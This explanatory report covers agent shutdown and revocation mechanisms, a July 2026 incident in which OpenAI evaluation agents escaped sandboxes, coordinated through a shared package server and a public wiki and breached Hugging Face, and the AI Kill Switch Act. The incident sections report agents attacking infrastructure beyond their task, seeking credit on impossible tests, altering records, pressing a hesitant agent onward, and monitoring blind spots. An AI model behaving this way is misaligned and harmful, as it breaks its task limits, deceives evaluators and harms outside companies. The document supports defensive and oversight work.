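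5. **Combine the reports.** Each service signs a report on its own part, and a separate verifier checks that the reports are complete and refer to the same shutdown.

The first two steps do not stop work that the company has already authorised. If the provider accepts the queued payment two seconds after the company retires the grant and one second before the provider's fence is ready, the payment goes through. The protocol does not undo the payment, but the provider must issue a receipt for it, so the company knows which payments went through.

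The fourth step is needed because two services can both correctly report that they have nothing pending while a message is travelling between them. The company's system might report an empty outbox just before it sends a payment request, and the provider might report an empty inbox just before the request arrives. Unique identifiers are also more reliable than comparing the number of messages sent and received, because one lost message and one duplicate would cancel out in the totals.

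An external gate such as Khan's SoundGate could be the fence for a company's own tools, but the provider would need its own.

### Quiescent, not quiescent or indeterminate

The protocol ends in one of three verdicts:

- **Quiescent** means that every fence is in place, the services have accounted for all work and messages under the old grant, and nothing new can rely on it.
- **Not quiescent** means that the verifier has found something still live, such as an open task or a message that nobody has accounted for.
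- **Indeterminate** means that evidence is missing, out of date or contradictory.

A timeout never turns a verdict of "indeterminate" or "not quiescent" into a success. If a service doesn't answer, the verdict stays "indeterminate" however long the company waits. If the verifier has evidence of a live task, the verdict stays "not quiescent" even when evidence is missing elsewhere.

Even the first verdict covers only one grant and the services on the list. It does not establish whether other programs are still running or whether earlier payments were legitimate.

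Zhu and Wang tested a small implementation in 17 cases on a local computer. The most useful of these gave a worker process a job, then sent it a cancellation that it acknowledged before trying to act:

| Intervention | Runs | Late action |
|---|---|---|
| Cancellation only | 2 | Accepted in both |
| Cancellation and a retired grant | 1 | Accepted |
| Cancellation, a retired grant and a fence | 2 | Rejected in both |

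The fence also worked after a restart and against a process that had read the ledger before the shutdown. All 17 cases gave the expected result. A separately written checker produced the same results and rejected all 44 records that the researchers deliberately falsified.

These tests show that the rules work together in a program, but they don't show that the rules would work for a company. The actions were harmless database-style records, no outside service took part, and labels such as "MCP" and "A2A" only described the kind of service each test case imitated.

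The protocol also needs a complete list of services, each with a fence and a reliable account of its pending work. Zhu and Wang prove that when a service provides neither, no verifier can always reach the right answer from the remaining evidence. A company whose agents use many outside services should therefore expect "indeterminate" often. This result is inconvenient, but it gives the security team a list of services to investigate, whereas a false confirmation would lead the team to stop investigating.

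### A shared agent with another source of authority

A simpler way to stop every descendant is to start at the orchestrator and revoke every agent below it. This works when each agent has only one parent. But suppose the accounts department and the travel department both use the same fraud-checking agent, which in turn delegates to an agent that looks up records:

```text
company -> accounts orchestrator -> fraud checker -> records agent
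company -> travel orchestrator   -> fraud checker
```

If the company revokes everything below the accounts orchestrator, the travel department loses its fraud checks too, although nobody withdrew its authority to use them.

Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, instead revoke a single delegation, which is one arrow in the diagram. An agent then loses its authority only if every path from a trusted starting point to that agent used the withdrawn arrow. If *G* is the whole graph, *e* is the withdrawn arrow and reach(*G*) is the set of agents that have at least one path, the agents to revoke are:

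reach(*G*) \ reach(*G* without *e*)

The software revokes only the agents that had authority before the withdrawal and have none afterwards. Withdrawing the accounts orchestrator's delegation to the fraud checker revokes no agents here, because the fraud checker and the records agent both still have authority through the travel department. They can no longer act for accounts through that delegation, but they keep working for travel.

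The opposite mistake is to revoke too little. If the records agent belonged to another company and the accounts orchestrator were the fraud checker's only parent, the fraud checker and the records agent should both lose their authority. A program that searches only its own company's register would stop the fraud checker but miss the records agent.

A shutdown order often withdraws many delegations at once, so the software that handles it has to work out their joint effect. Suppose both departments withdraw their delegations to the fraud checker. Either withdrawal alone would revoke no one, because the other path would remain, but together they leave the fraud checker with no path. Liu and colleagues tested about 40,000 such combinations on randomly generated graphs. In roughly 21% of them, adding up the results of the separate withdrawals missed at least one agent that had lost its authority.

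VERA also lets a service check the result without contacting a central authority. The parent's organisation signs each delegation, and the child's organisation signs a complete list of the delegations the child has accepted. The signed list prevents anyone from making a legitimate agent look cut off by leaving out one of its parents.

Liu and colleagues ran 25 combinations of workflow and input in LangGraph, each 20 times. In 13 of the 25, at least one agent had several parents. They then tried 320 withdrawals in which a shared agent had another valid parent. Every time, VERA preserved the shared agent and revoking the whole subtree stopped it.

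The score of 320 to 0 follows from the two definitions, and the repeated runs were nearly the same, so it is more a check that the software is correct than a measure of its benefit. How often real agents have several parents matters more, but there is little evidence on that. The researchers extracted 47 workflow graphs from open-source LangGraph applications, and 31 had a step with more than one parent. However, these graphs show the order of steps in a program, not necessarily who delegated authority to whom.

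VERA assumes that one valid path is enough for an agent to keep its authority. A company that requires two departments to approve an agent jointly would need a different rule. Preserving a shared agent would also be wrong if an attacker had taken it over, and Liu and colleagues accept that revoking the agent itself is better in that case.

A shared agent that survives could still finish a job it started under the withdrawn grant. Zhu and Wang therefore look at each job as well as each agent. A job can continue only if the system newly authorises the same remaining work under another valid grant, with no wider effect. If the job needed both grants from the start, losing one ends it. Maria's fraudulent payment would have to stop even if the payment agent also worked for the travel department, unless that department had independently authorised that payment.

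### A revocation that arrives but is not enforced

Once a company knows which agents should lose their authority, the services that accept their tokens need that information. OAuth has a standard way to ask an authorization server to invalidate a particular token. The server registers the revocation immediately, but a bank that checks tokens without contacting the server each time may keep accepting the revoked token.

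The OpenID Foundation's Shared Signals Framework addresses this by sending security events, such as the end of a user's session, to the services that need them. South says it can spread revocations almost immediately. *Agent Authenticator* (2026), a proposed credential system for agents, uses it to destroy an agent's keys as soon as the company's identity provider reports a revocation. But South considers revocation "largely unsolved" for tokens, such as macaroons, that agents can narrow and pass on without contacting a server, because the original issuer may not know who holds the copies.

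A revocation message may have no effect even if it arrives. Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026) tested this in *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, a separate study from VERA, using Keycloak, an open-source identity server, on 16 cloud machines. Keycloak sent each revocation to two receivers. Each receiver was supposed to forward it to four gateways, which allow or block an agent's tool calls. The researchers then blocked the connection between the second receiver and its gateways.

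The second receiver acknowledged and stored every revocation, so delivery had succeeded from Keycloak's side. Its four gateways still let through all 112 calls assigned to them, out of 225 in total, and each of the 112 changed a real file or database. When the connection was intact, none of the 225 calls took effect.

The proportion does not generalize, because the researchers had assigned about half the calls to the second receiver in advance. But the records up to that point were identical to those of a successful revocation, so a program that checks only whether receivers have stored the message cannot tell the two situations apart. Liu and colleagues therefore count a revocation as complete only when every gateway confirms that it is refusing calls and a separate check of the files and databases finds no further changes during a set period.

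They repeated the test with a live agent that could react to refusals and choose its next step. After its authority had ended, the agent made 145 changes across 20 runs with the blocked connection and none across 20 runs with normal delivery.

### Authority that lapses unless someone renews it

A company can avoid depending on a revocation message by giving agents a lease, which is authority that expires on its own. *Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials* (Deochake, 2026) applies leases to agents that start sub-agents. In one of its examples, an operator stops a coding orchestrator that has begun to write insecure code, but its 50 sub-agents, which Deochake calls zombie agents, hold tokens valid for an hour and keep submitting changes until the tokens expire.

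In his design, a sub-agent needs regular evidence that its parent is still active:

1. The orchestrator signs a short message, the heartbeat, at fixed intervals and sends it to its sub-agents. The heartbeat states the current time period.
2. When a sub-agent contacts a service, it signs a proof that includes the latest heartbeat.
3. The service checks both signatures and compares the heartbeat with its own clock. If the heartbeat is too old, the service refuses the request.

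To shut down the sub-agents, the operator only has to stop the orchestrator's heartbeat. No message has to reach the sub-agents or the service. The longest time for which a sub-agent can continue to authenticate is:

freshness window + heartbeat interval + clock error

The freshness window is how old a heartbeat can be before a service refuses it. With Deochake's recommended interval of ten seconds, revocation takes a total of 40 seconds in the worst case. He reports that this is 90 times shorter than with OAuth, but this figure assumes that OAuth tokens last an hour. If they last five minutes, it is 7.5 times shorter.

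Deochake, who works for the security company SentinelOne, tested his own design with agents that used GPT-4o-mini. Checking heartbeats made tool calls take 0.71% longer. After revocation, no tool call got through, even when a prompt injection had got past the agents' other safeguards. All 49 agents in a four-level hierarchy lost access within the predicted time.

Deochake acknowledges that the design relies on a person or another system to notice that the orchestrator is misbehaving and stop it. He also acknowledges that an attacker who steals the orchestrator's signing key can keep producing heartbeats, so the company would have to send the services a revocation after all. He therefore wants the key kept in secure hardware.

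A heartbeat also only controls whether an agent can authenticate. If the payment provider has already queued the request and does not check again before paying, the payment goes through even after the heartbeat stops. To prevent this, the provider would have to check the grant at the moment of payment, as a fence does.

### How many actions fit in the window

The harm that agents can do after a shutdown order depends on how fast they act as well as on how long their authority lasts. Parakhin (2026), in *The Bureaucracy of Speed*, multiplies the two. For a fleet, the calculation is:

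number of agents × actions per second per agent × seconds until authority ends

If 500 agents each act once every ten seconds, they take 50 actions a second. They could take 50 × 300 = 15,000 actions after the shutdown order if their tokens last five minutes, or 50 × 15 = 750 if their tokens last 15 seconds.

These are upper limits because they assume that every agent received a new token just before the order and kept working. If the agents had renewed their tokens at random times, on average half of each token's life would be left, and the totals would be about 7,500 and 375.

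Parakhin also examines credentials that allow an agent a fixed number of actions before it has to request a new credential. South recommends such limits for fast agents. If the company has revoked the agent, the server refuses its next request for a credential, so the agent's speed doesn't affect how many actions it can take after revocation. The table compares these limits with time-based limits for the same 500 agents.

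| Authority ends after | One action every 10 seconds | One action every second |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 180,000 | 1,800,000 |
| 5 minutes | 15,000 | 150,000 |
| 40 seconds (heartbeat, worst case) | 2,000 | 20,000 |
| 15 seconds | 750 | 7,500 |
| 5 actions per agent | 2,500 | 2,500 |

In Parakhin's simulation of a fast agent, a lease allowed 6,000 unauthorised actions, a pushed revocation allowed 500, and a 50-action limit allowed exactly 50. The simulation used no real agents, and its results mostly reproduce the formulas he put into it. Parakhin works for Okta, which sells identity software.

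His limit of 50 would be a poor choice for the slower fleet. The 500 agents could take 25,000 actions in total, more than with a five-minute token, and an agent that used its allowance slowly could keep its authority for over eight minutes. Action limits therefore work best with an expiry time, so that authority ends at whichever limit the agent reaches first.

A pushed revocation that reaches every service within a second would allow only about 50 actions, far fewer than any lease in the table. But if it fails to reach a service, the agents can continue there until their tokens expire. It makes sense to use both, because the pushed message is faster and a short lease limits how long agents can continue if the message is lost.

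None of these numbers measures how much harm an action does. At Maria's company, 750 further payments to the attacker would be a disaster, but the same number of database lookups might be harmless.

### What happens when the issuer fails

Short leases make every agent depend on the authorization server that renews them. If that server is down for 15 seconds, every 15-second token expires before it recovers, and the whole fleet stops. With five-minute tokens that agents renew only on expiry, the same outage would delay about 25 of the 500 agents.

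With heartbeats, sub-agents' access depends on the orchestrator instead of the server. Deochake acknowledges that a service cannot tell whether an orchestrator has lost its network connection or been stopped by an operator, so the sub-agents lose access in either case. He considers this the right way to fail, and for payments it is. But an agent that stops halfway through a task can still cause trouble, for example if it has paid a supplier but not yet recorded the payment.

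To reduce false stops, he proposes preparing heartbeats in advance, sending them by several routes, and allowing a grace period before services refuse requests. He reports that with these measures, only 0.01% of legitimate requests failed under extreme packet loss. But a crashed orchestrator is a worse problem than lost packets, and a grace period gives revoked agents the same extra time as healthy ones.

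Short leases also mean more work for the server. Renewing 500 tokens every 15 seconds takes about 33 requests a second, compared with fewer than two for five-minute tokens. Most servers can handle that, but a company with a hundred times as many agents would need to plan for the load.

A service could instead keep accepting expired tokens whenever it cannot reach the issuer. This would keep legitimate agents running, but an attacker who blocked the connection to the issuer could also keep a revoked agent running.

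A company can set different lease lengths for different agents. An agent that only reads public documents could have a lease of several minutes, while the payment agent could have one of a few seconds or need a fresh check for each payment. An outage would then stop payments quickly and leave most other work running.

### Three agents cut off and one mistake

A company that suspects only a few of its agents will want to stop those and leave the others running. OpenAI recommends revoking only as much authority as is needed to contain the problem. To do this, the company must be able to tell its agents apart, which it cannot do if they all share one key.

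In *Optional Traps*, Ghifiardi (2026) tested this in a small laboratory system. Agents instructed to attack tried to export records through a gateway. Each agent had its own signed identity. Ghifiardi had planted a fake access key on a page where an attacker might look for one, and any agent that used the key lost its access for 15 minutes.

In one run with five attacking agents and one legitimate agent, three attackers used the fake key. The gateway revoked each attacker's access on first use, so most of the delay was the time the agents took to try the key. They were cut off 39, 54 and 59 seconds after the gateway had shown them the key, and it refused their 58 later requests. The other agents kept their access. In a separate test, where another program sent the alert, the gateway refused the attacker about 0.3 seconds after its login attempt began, while a legitimate client completed all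 100 of its requests.

In another run, the legitimate agent made the same mistake as the attackers. Its instructions contained the correct key, but it opened the page with the fake one, chose that key instead and lost its access. Such traps rest on the assumption that honest users have no reason to touch them, but a language model that explores its surroundings and tries whatever looks useful may do so anyway.

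Ghifiardi ran each of these group tests only once, with small models on a local computer. The attackers in the first run sent all their export requests to an address that did not exist, so they would have failed even without revocation. In a more careful experiment with 60 sessions, removing the page that leaked a real key prevented every theft. Replacing the page with the trap prevented no more thefts, but it identified the attacker in 19 of 20 sessions.

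He concludes that a company should treat the use of a trap as strong evidence but not proof, and respond with a reversible step, such as his 15-minute suspension. A suspension that short may not stop a real attacker unless someone investigates before it ends. It also applies only to the agent that used the key. If that agent had already passed work to others under their own identities, the suspension would not have made the gateway refuse them, and the company would need a record of its delegations to find them.

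## Agents that were never meant to meet: the Hugging Face incident of July 2026

A record of delegations covers only the hand-offs that a company knows about. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing agents separately when they found each other, divided up work and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had connected these agents, so no delegation chain linked them. In its technical report of August 2026, OpenAI calls this the first known case of a group of automated agents attacking without authorisation.

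The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test that requires a model to exploit a specified weakness in a piece of software. To measure the most its models could do, OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Each agent worked on its own task in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer. Most of the agents involved used an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and did not intend to release. The others used GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to the public.

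### From a note on a server to an outage

All the sandboxes could reach an internal server running Artifactory, a program that supplies software packages. On 12 May, during a training run, an agent could not get a protein database file it needed, so it left a note on the server asking any agent that had the file to upload it. Other agents found notes like this the next day and added their own, using the server as a message board.

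By 26 May, agents had also gained internet access that OpenAI had not intended. Around that time, an internal team noticed both the message board and the internet access. On 26 June, agents obtained administrator rights on the server. A security tool raised an alert the next day, and the staff on call traced the activity to an ExploitGym evaluation whose agents were using the server as a message board. They advised that there was no need to stop the evaluation.

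The agents' traffic brought the server down on 4 July. This time, OpenAI's responders found an administrator account that the agents had created. They took the server offline, revoked the agents' credentials and rebuilt the server, which also erased the board. Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that the leaders of the July response did not know about the board, although another team had seen it in May.

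### The attack and its discovery

On 8 July, agents again got past their isolation and started a new message board. Two days later, one of them posted 14 working credentials of Hugging Face users. Between 11 and 13 July, agents ran their own commands on 41 of the worker processes behind Hugging Face's dataset service, collected production credentials and downloaded four private code repositories.

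Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July and disclosed the attack on 16 July. By then, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, it had reported the intrusion to law enforcement and knew that an autonomous agent was responsible, but not whose it was. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events.

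OpenAI noticed the activity only on 19 July, after agents had turned to its own infrastructure. A security tool raised an alert at 12:03 UTC, and responders began to stop the evaluation at 17:37. In between, agents read 956 stored secrets and gained administrator access to a research cluster. The next day, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and contacted the company. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials in its own response, which helped connect the two investigations. OpenAI disclosed its involvement on 21 July.

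### 1,200 agents on one board

The most detailed account of how the agents worked together is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. METR found that roughly 1,200 agents used the new board between 8 and 13 July and sent over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

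The agent that started the board had concluded that its task was impossible, and it asked for ideas in its first message. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. Many were in the same position. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board came from those 198.

One agent, PHASEONE[big] (the brackets mark a redaction), did much of the organising. It had the same task as the board's founder but a much larger remaining budget, so the founder passed its notes to PHASEONE[big], which then gave out hundreds of assignments, about 10% of those on the board while it was active. In a random sample of 30 agents, 9 had received work from it, directly or through other agents. Most of this work concerned ways to get credit for impossible tasks. PHASEONE[big] also assigned some work on the Hugging Face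 attack, but METR does not consider it one of the attack's main coordinators.

The agents developed rough controls of their own. They marked who owned shared resources, asked each other to hold off and allowed vetoes. These rules worked unevenly, and one agent proposed a risky step, gave the others about 40 seconds to object and went ahead. After an agent accidentally posted under another's name, some began to sign their messages cryptographically. By the end of 13 July, at least 19 agents had published keys. One agent appears to have acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

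Many agents recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task. METR looked at 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, and over 90% joined in, though some perhaps only briefly. In one case OpenAI describes, an agent reasoned that it should not harm real infrastructure and paused. Another agent then told it to proceed and gave it a six-minute deadline.

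OpenAI trains its models to cooperate through an approved tool, and it believes this habit carried over to unapproved channels. This explanation is plausible, but METR did not investigate it. It also fits only part of the earlier research on trust between agents, which found that many models were no more likely to obey another agent than a user.

### METR's access and its AI analysts

Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They received the contents of the main board and about 1,300 transcripts, including the reasoning the models wrote before acting. They could not run the research model themselves or search OpenAI's systems directly.

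OpenAI set the period under investigation, 26 June to 13 July. The investigation did not cover the May training runs, the later attack on OpenAI's own systems or the quality of OpenAI's response. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report. METR states that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. METR took no payment but used free access to OpenAI's models, which it values at about $400,000. It also acknowledges considering that its report might discourage companies from inviting investigators, though it stands by its findings.

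Many transcripts were millions of tokens long, so the researchers had GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the analysis. About 5% of the agents in the attack had used the same model. METR caught its GPT-5.6 Sol analyst overlooking a large amount of data, inventing differences between two datasets and uncritically adopting the viewpoint of the agents it was studying. METR found no case of it lying but could not rule that out.

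Some of METR's figures are therefore more reliable than others. To test whether its collection of transcripts was complete, METR randomly sampled 100 messages and looked for the agents that wrote them. It concluded that the transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. But most transcripts were missing some activity, and agents had altered records in at least 7% of them, apparently only as small tests.

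The dates and the systems the agents entered are well documented, partly because Hugging Face kept its own records. The agents' motives have to be inferred. METR thinks they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automated scorer worked, while OpenAI gives more weight to their search for solutions. According to OpenAI, the attack did not improve their scores, because its scorer did not perform the check that the agents anticipated.

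### Controls that treated each run as separate

OpenAI's sandboxes limited what each run could reach, on the assumption that the runs would stay separate. But all the runs used one package server, which did not keep their activity apart. In Maria's company, the accounts and travel agents might have no permission to contact each other but still be able to write to the same shared drive. Working out which agents can communicate means including every place where one can write and another can read.

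Many runs also used the same credential for the server. This made the runs hard to tell apart and gave them the same starting point, so an agent that found a way to gain more access could tell others how to repeat it. OpenAI removed the shared credential from new research runs after the July outage, but the second board did not depend on that credential.

Ending a run did not remove the material its agents had left on the server. On 19 July, agents using a different model found some of this material and used it to regain administrator rights. No agent had delegated anything to these later agents, so a list of the earlier agents' descendants would not have included them. This is one more reason for a company to seek proof that no authority remains after a shutdown.

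OpenAI had some monitoring in place, but it had concentrated its review of models' reasoning on internal coding work. Most alerts from research runs concerned infrastructure, such as unusual network activity or a server failure, and each could be mistaken for a problem with one system or one evaluation. A single note on a server also looks harmless. The suspicious fact was that many supposedly unrelated runs were writing to the same place and reading each other's entries. A monitor has to compare runs to detect this, whereas sequence-level review follows the steps of one task. Counting the server's writes by run might have revealed this pattern, since the traffic was heavy enough to cause an outage.

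People at OpenAI saw the board twice before the attack, so better monitoring would not have solved everything. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reads the technical report as evidence that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them. That reading is fair, and OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have led to an earlier response. Stopping the June evaluation might not have prevented the attack, though, because about a day after evaluations resumed in July, the agents had a new board on a server that OpenAI had just rebuilt.

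| Event | Time until OpenAI began to stop ExploitGym on 19 July |
|---|---|
| An internal team sees the first board (about 26 May) | nearly 8 weeks |
| Staff on call decide not to stop the evaluation (27 June) | 22 days |
| Agents start the second board (8 July) | 11 days |
| Agents first extract data from Hugging Face's servers (11 July) | 8½ days |
| The alert that led to the shutdown (19 July) | 5½ hours |

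A company can't carry out a stop order completely without a full list of what is running. Stopping the evaluation did not stop the research model everywhere. By 23 July, staff had reported that every workload using that family of models was shut down. Six days later, OpenAI found another version from the family still in light use and shut it down too.

### Posts on a public wiki

AI agents also used an unplanned channel outside OpenAI's systems. On collusion.wiki, independent researchers published about 18,000 posts that agents had left on public websites, mostly on a nearly abandoned German-language wiki. The agents had a timed task that involved looking up facts online, and were apparently supposed to read the internet but not write to it. Many received questions that other agents had already answered, so they used the wiki to exchange answers. They made about 13,000 edits in the week from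 16 June.

The researchers attribute the posts to agents running inside OpenAI. Many agents gave themselves names that included "OpenAI", and 98.5% of about 17,000 edits came from Microsoft's cloud service, which OpenAI uses. Visitors from internet addresses registered to OpenAI began viewing the pages on 21 June, and the posts almost stopped a day later. This is strong circumstantial evidence, but the researchers could see only what the agents posted, not their reasoning, and don't know whether the task was part of training or a test. More than 3,700 names appeared, but they are not a reliable count of agents because the agents chose their own names.

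The researchers believe that these agents were distinct from the group that attacked Hugging Face. If the researchers are right about OpenAI, some of its employees knew about cooperation between separate runs less than a week before their colleagues decided not to stop the June evaluation. The case also shows a limit of securing shared servers. A company can't rebuild or monitor a website that belongs to someone else, so it has to control what its agents can send out.

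### A test with reduced safeguards and ordinary deployments

OpenAI argues that its products would have behaved very differently. The filters it uses for customers would have flagged the ExploitGym work as dangerous. When OpenAI repeated the test with the harness and instructions of its coding product, Codex, the models' tendency to break into systems outside the task fell to less than 1% of its previous level. Codex's optional reviewing model would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run OpenAI checked.

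OpenAI describes the last two results as preliminary, and the two August reports contain no outside confirmation of them. METR did not test the filters but thinks they would probably have blocked many of the actions. The incident is poor evidence of how often ordinary agents will attack another company, because few businesses run tens of thousands of agents at once, give them hacking tasks that may be impossible and let some of them work for days with the filters off.

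The incident also shows how agents can come to cooperate without permission. The first request on the board was for a protein file, not a hacking tool. A few days earlier, an agent that could not open the links in a spreadsheet task had tried to get around its network restrictions. Ordinary agents often run into missing files and broken links. A filter that looks for cyberattacks would have little reason to block a polite request for a file, even if that request leads agents to start working as a group.

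A lower escape rate per agent may also be less reassuring when there are many agents. Suppose each of 10,000 agents has an independent one in 10,000 chance of finding a way out. The chance that at least one succeeds is about 63%, and if the agents share a message board, one agent's success may let all of them out. On 11 July, hundreds of agents switched to the Hugging Face attack after one found a way in and another posted a working copy of the method.

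The conditions that let this happen are also common. Many companies have shared servers and passwords, and their alerts go to different teams. Those weaknesses would matter even with agents much less capable than OpenAI's research model.

### Thirty minutes to rule out a false alarm

Immediately after the incident, OpenAI paused research-cluster workloads in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools with internet access, and reviewed each one before letting it resume. In August, it announced that it had also paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold then, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026).

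Some of the repairs address the shared infrastructure. OpenAI removed Artifactory from the research sandboxes and reduced standing privileges. High-risk code now has to run in a virtual machine behind two separate layers of network controls, so one faulty server should no longer open a path for every run.

OpenAI also extended its monitoring to research runs that use tools. Automated investigators examine the models' actions and available reasoning, and the company aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of finding something concerning. If the alert suggests a serious breach and staff cannot show within another 30 minutes that it is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Help Net Security reports that this monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing power needed for the work it covers.

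OpenAI claims its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the Hugging Face breach. This may be true, but the company improved its monitors knowing what to look for. An earlier alert also might not have helped, since staff received one in June and let the evaluation continue. The new rule for responders is probably more important, because it makes pausing the default when they are unsure.

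In August, OpenAI was still developing tools to halt evaluations across the company by type of workload, agent or task, and to end them automatically if nobody answers an alert. It was also revising its incident plan so that unauthorised coordination between runs would trigger a formal response, and named people would be responsible for deciding whether to stop.

### Eleven days without training

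Despite these measures, a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access in September. OpenAI contained the incident, then paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, along with other work in which those models used tools. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* dates the incident to 2 September. But OpenAI says the pause lasted 11 days and ended on 1 October, which suggests it began on 20 September.

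This was a fleet-wide stop by company order. Stopping every agent meant that OpenAI did not first have to work out which ones were involved, but it also halted harmless research. OpenAI decided when to pause, what the pause covered and when to end it, and the public evidence that everything stopped is its own statement. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill that followed the Hugging Face incident, deals with who must be able to stop a fleet.

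During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents escaped sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet, according to the company's statement in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. They also found new ways to communicate across the barriers between them, even though this was more than two months after the attack on Hugging Face and after a major overhaul.

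OpenAI fixed the flaws it had found, improved its monitoring and shutdown systems, and resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its most advanced models on 1 October. It barred internet access during their training. The company said it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit while concealing their activity" from its monitors. That does not rule out a route that is difficult to exploit, or one whose use the monitors would detect, so the monitors still have to work and someone has to act on their alerts.

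On 22 October, two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, published the results of a pilot review from earlier in the year that had found weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring. One flaw could have let agents keep hundreds of actions from being monitored, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports. OpenAI said it had since fixed every flaw that affected the safeguards on its products, but the two organisations had not verified the fixes. By then, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity linked to its agents.

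## Who must be able to stop a fleet: the AI Kill Switch Act and the stand-down drill

When OpenAI paused its models in September 2026, it decided for itself what to stop and when to restart. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill by Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran, would let the US government order such a stop in an emergency. It would also require large AI companies to keep ready the means to stop their systems.

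Lieu and Moran introduced the bill on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack. Lieu had probably planned most of it before the attack was public, because the copy on his website has a drafting date of 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the attack. This weakens the concern, raised in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), that the bill is a knee-jerk reaction to a single incident.

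### What the bill requires

The bill covers a company only if it meets three conditions:

- The AI system took more than $100 million of computing power to develop, at US cloud prices.
- The company runs the system, or another system that incorporates it, and offers the technology to outsiders, for example as a hosted service.
- The company and its affiliates earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year.

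Personal, academic and non-commercial uses are exempt. The secretary of homeland security would update the definitions every year, so these limits could change.

Within 90 days of the bill becoming law, the secretary would have to issue a rule requiring these companies to be able to stop the model from processing requests, cut off users' access to it and shut it down completely. They would also need to be able to suspend a single account, user or pattern of use. This last ability matters most for agents, because it could stop one customer's agents without stopping everyone else's.

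Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* lists milder measures among the required abilities, such as reducing a model's computing power or disabling one of its capabilities. Under the bill's text, the secretary only has to consider requiring these. The department's voluntary standards for shutting down a system would be due after 180 days, three months after the rule, so companies might have to build a shutdown mechanism before the standards are available.

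### Who could order a shutdown

Companies could use their switches at any time. The secretary could order a company to act after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence and determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. The company would carry out the order itself, and Anadolu Agency reports that the government would get no direct access to its servers.

The company would then have to preserve the model and its records, notify operators and users where practicable, and confirm that it had carried out the order. The department would verify this through an audit, an inspection or the system's own data. This check is sensible because work often continues after a cancellation has been acknowledged.

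A company could ask the secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, but it would have to obey the order in the meantime. If the secretary did not answer within five days, the request would fail. The company could also go to a federal appeals court. Fines would run up to $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions. At the higher rate, a company that earned the minimum $500 million would owe that full amount after 25 days, but the largest developers could afford to hold out much longer.

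The definition of a covered incident is both too broad and too narrow. It includes sabotaging a shutdown, hiding actions from a monitor, and unintended conduct that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage. It also includes any case in which a system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, with no minimum harm. Read literally, this could cover Maria's payment agent when it pays a fraudster because of a hidden line in an invoice. An order must be proportionate, so nobody is likely to shut down a model over one invoice. But companies must report covered incidents within 15 days, so they might have to report many ordinary prompt injections.

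The definition also excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing". The attack on Hugging Face began in a test, and most of the agents used a model that OpenAI had not released, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). A lawyer could argue that an attack on another company's servers is outside the test wherever it started, but the bill's text does not settle this. Garrett Gross, writing in SC Media, mentions similar breaches by models from Anthropic and Meta. Those also began during testing, so the bill may not cover some of the clearest recent cases of out-of-control agents.

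On 26 November 2026 the bill, now numbered H.R. 9917, was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, whom House Democrats had just elected to their fourth-highest post, wanted the House to pass it before the current Congress ends on 3 January. If Congress does not pass it by then, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

### Other proposals in Washington and the EU's stop button

Republican Senator John Kennedy proposed the AI Emergency Button Act, which would require anyone selling an advanced AI model in the United States to give it a kill switch. The companies would decide when to use it, according to News' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). On 16 September, Kennedy asked the Senate to advance the bill by unanimous consent, which a single objection can block. Rand Paul, another Republican, objected that the requirement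 was so open-ended that it might apply to search engines and software that checks prescriptions. He proposed a committee to study the risks instead, and Kennedy refused.

The day before, senators in both parties had expected none of the AI bills to move, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*.

WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) describes two other proposals that give the job to different parts of government. The FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". This power could apply before a model is released, whereas the Kill Switch Act probably could not. The Stop Rogue AI Act would ask NIST to develop ways for organisations to discover, track and control agents. This matters for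 shutdown because a company has to know which agents it has before it can stop them all.

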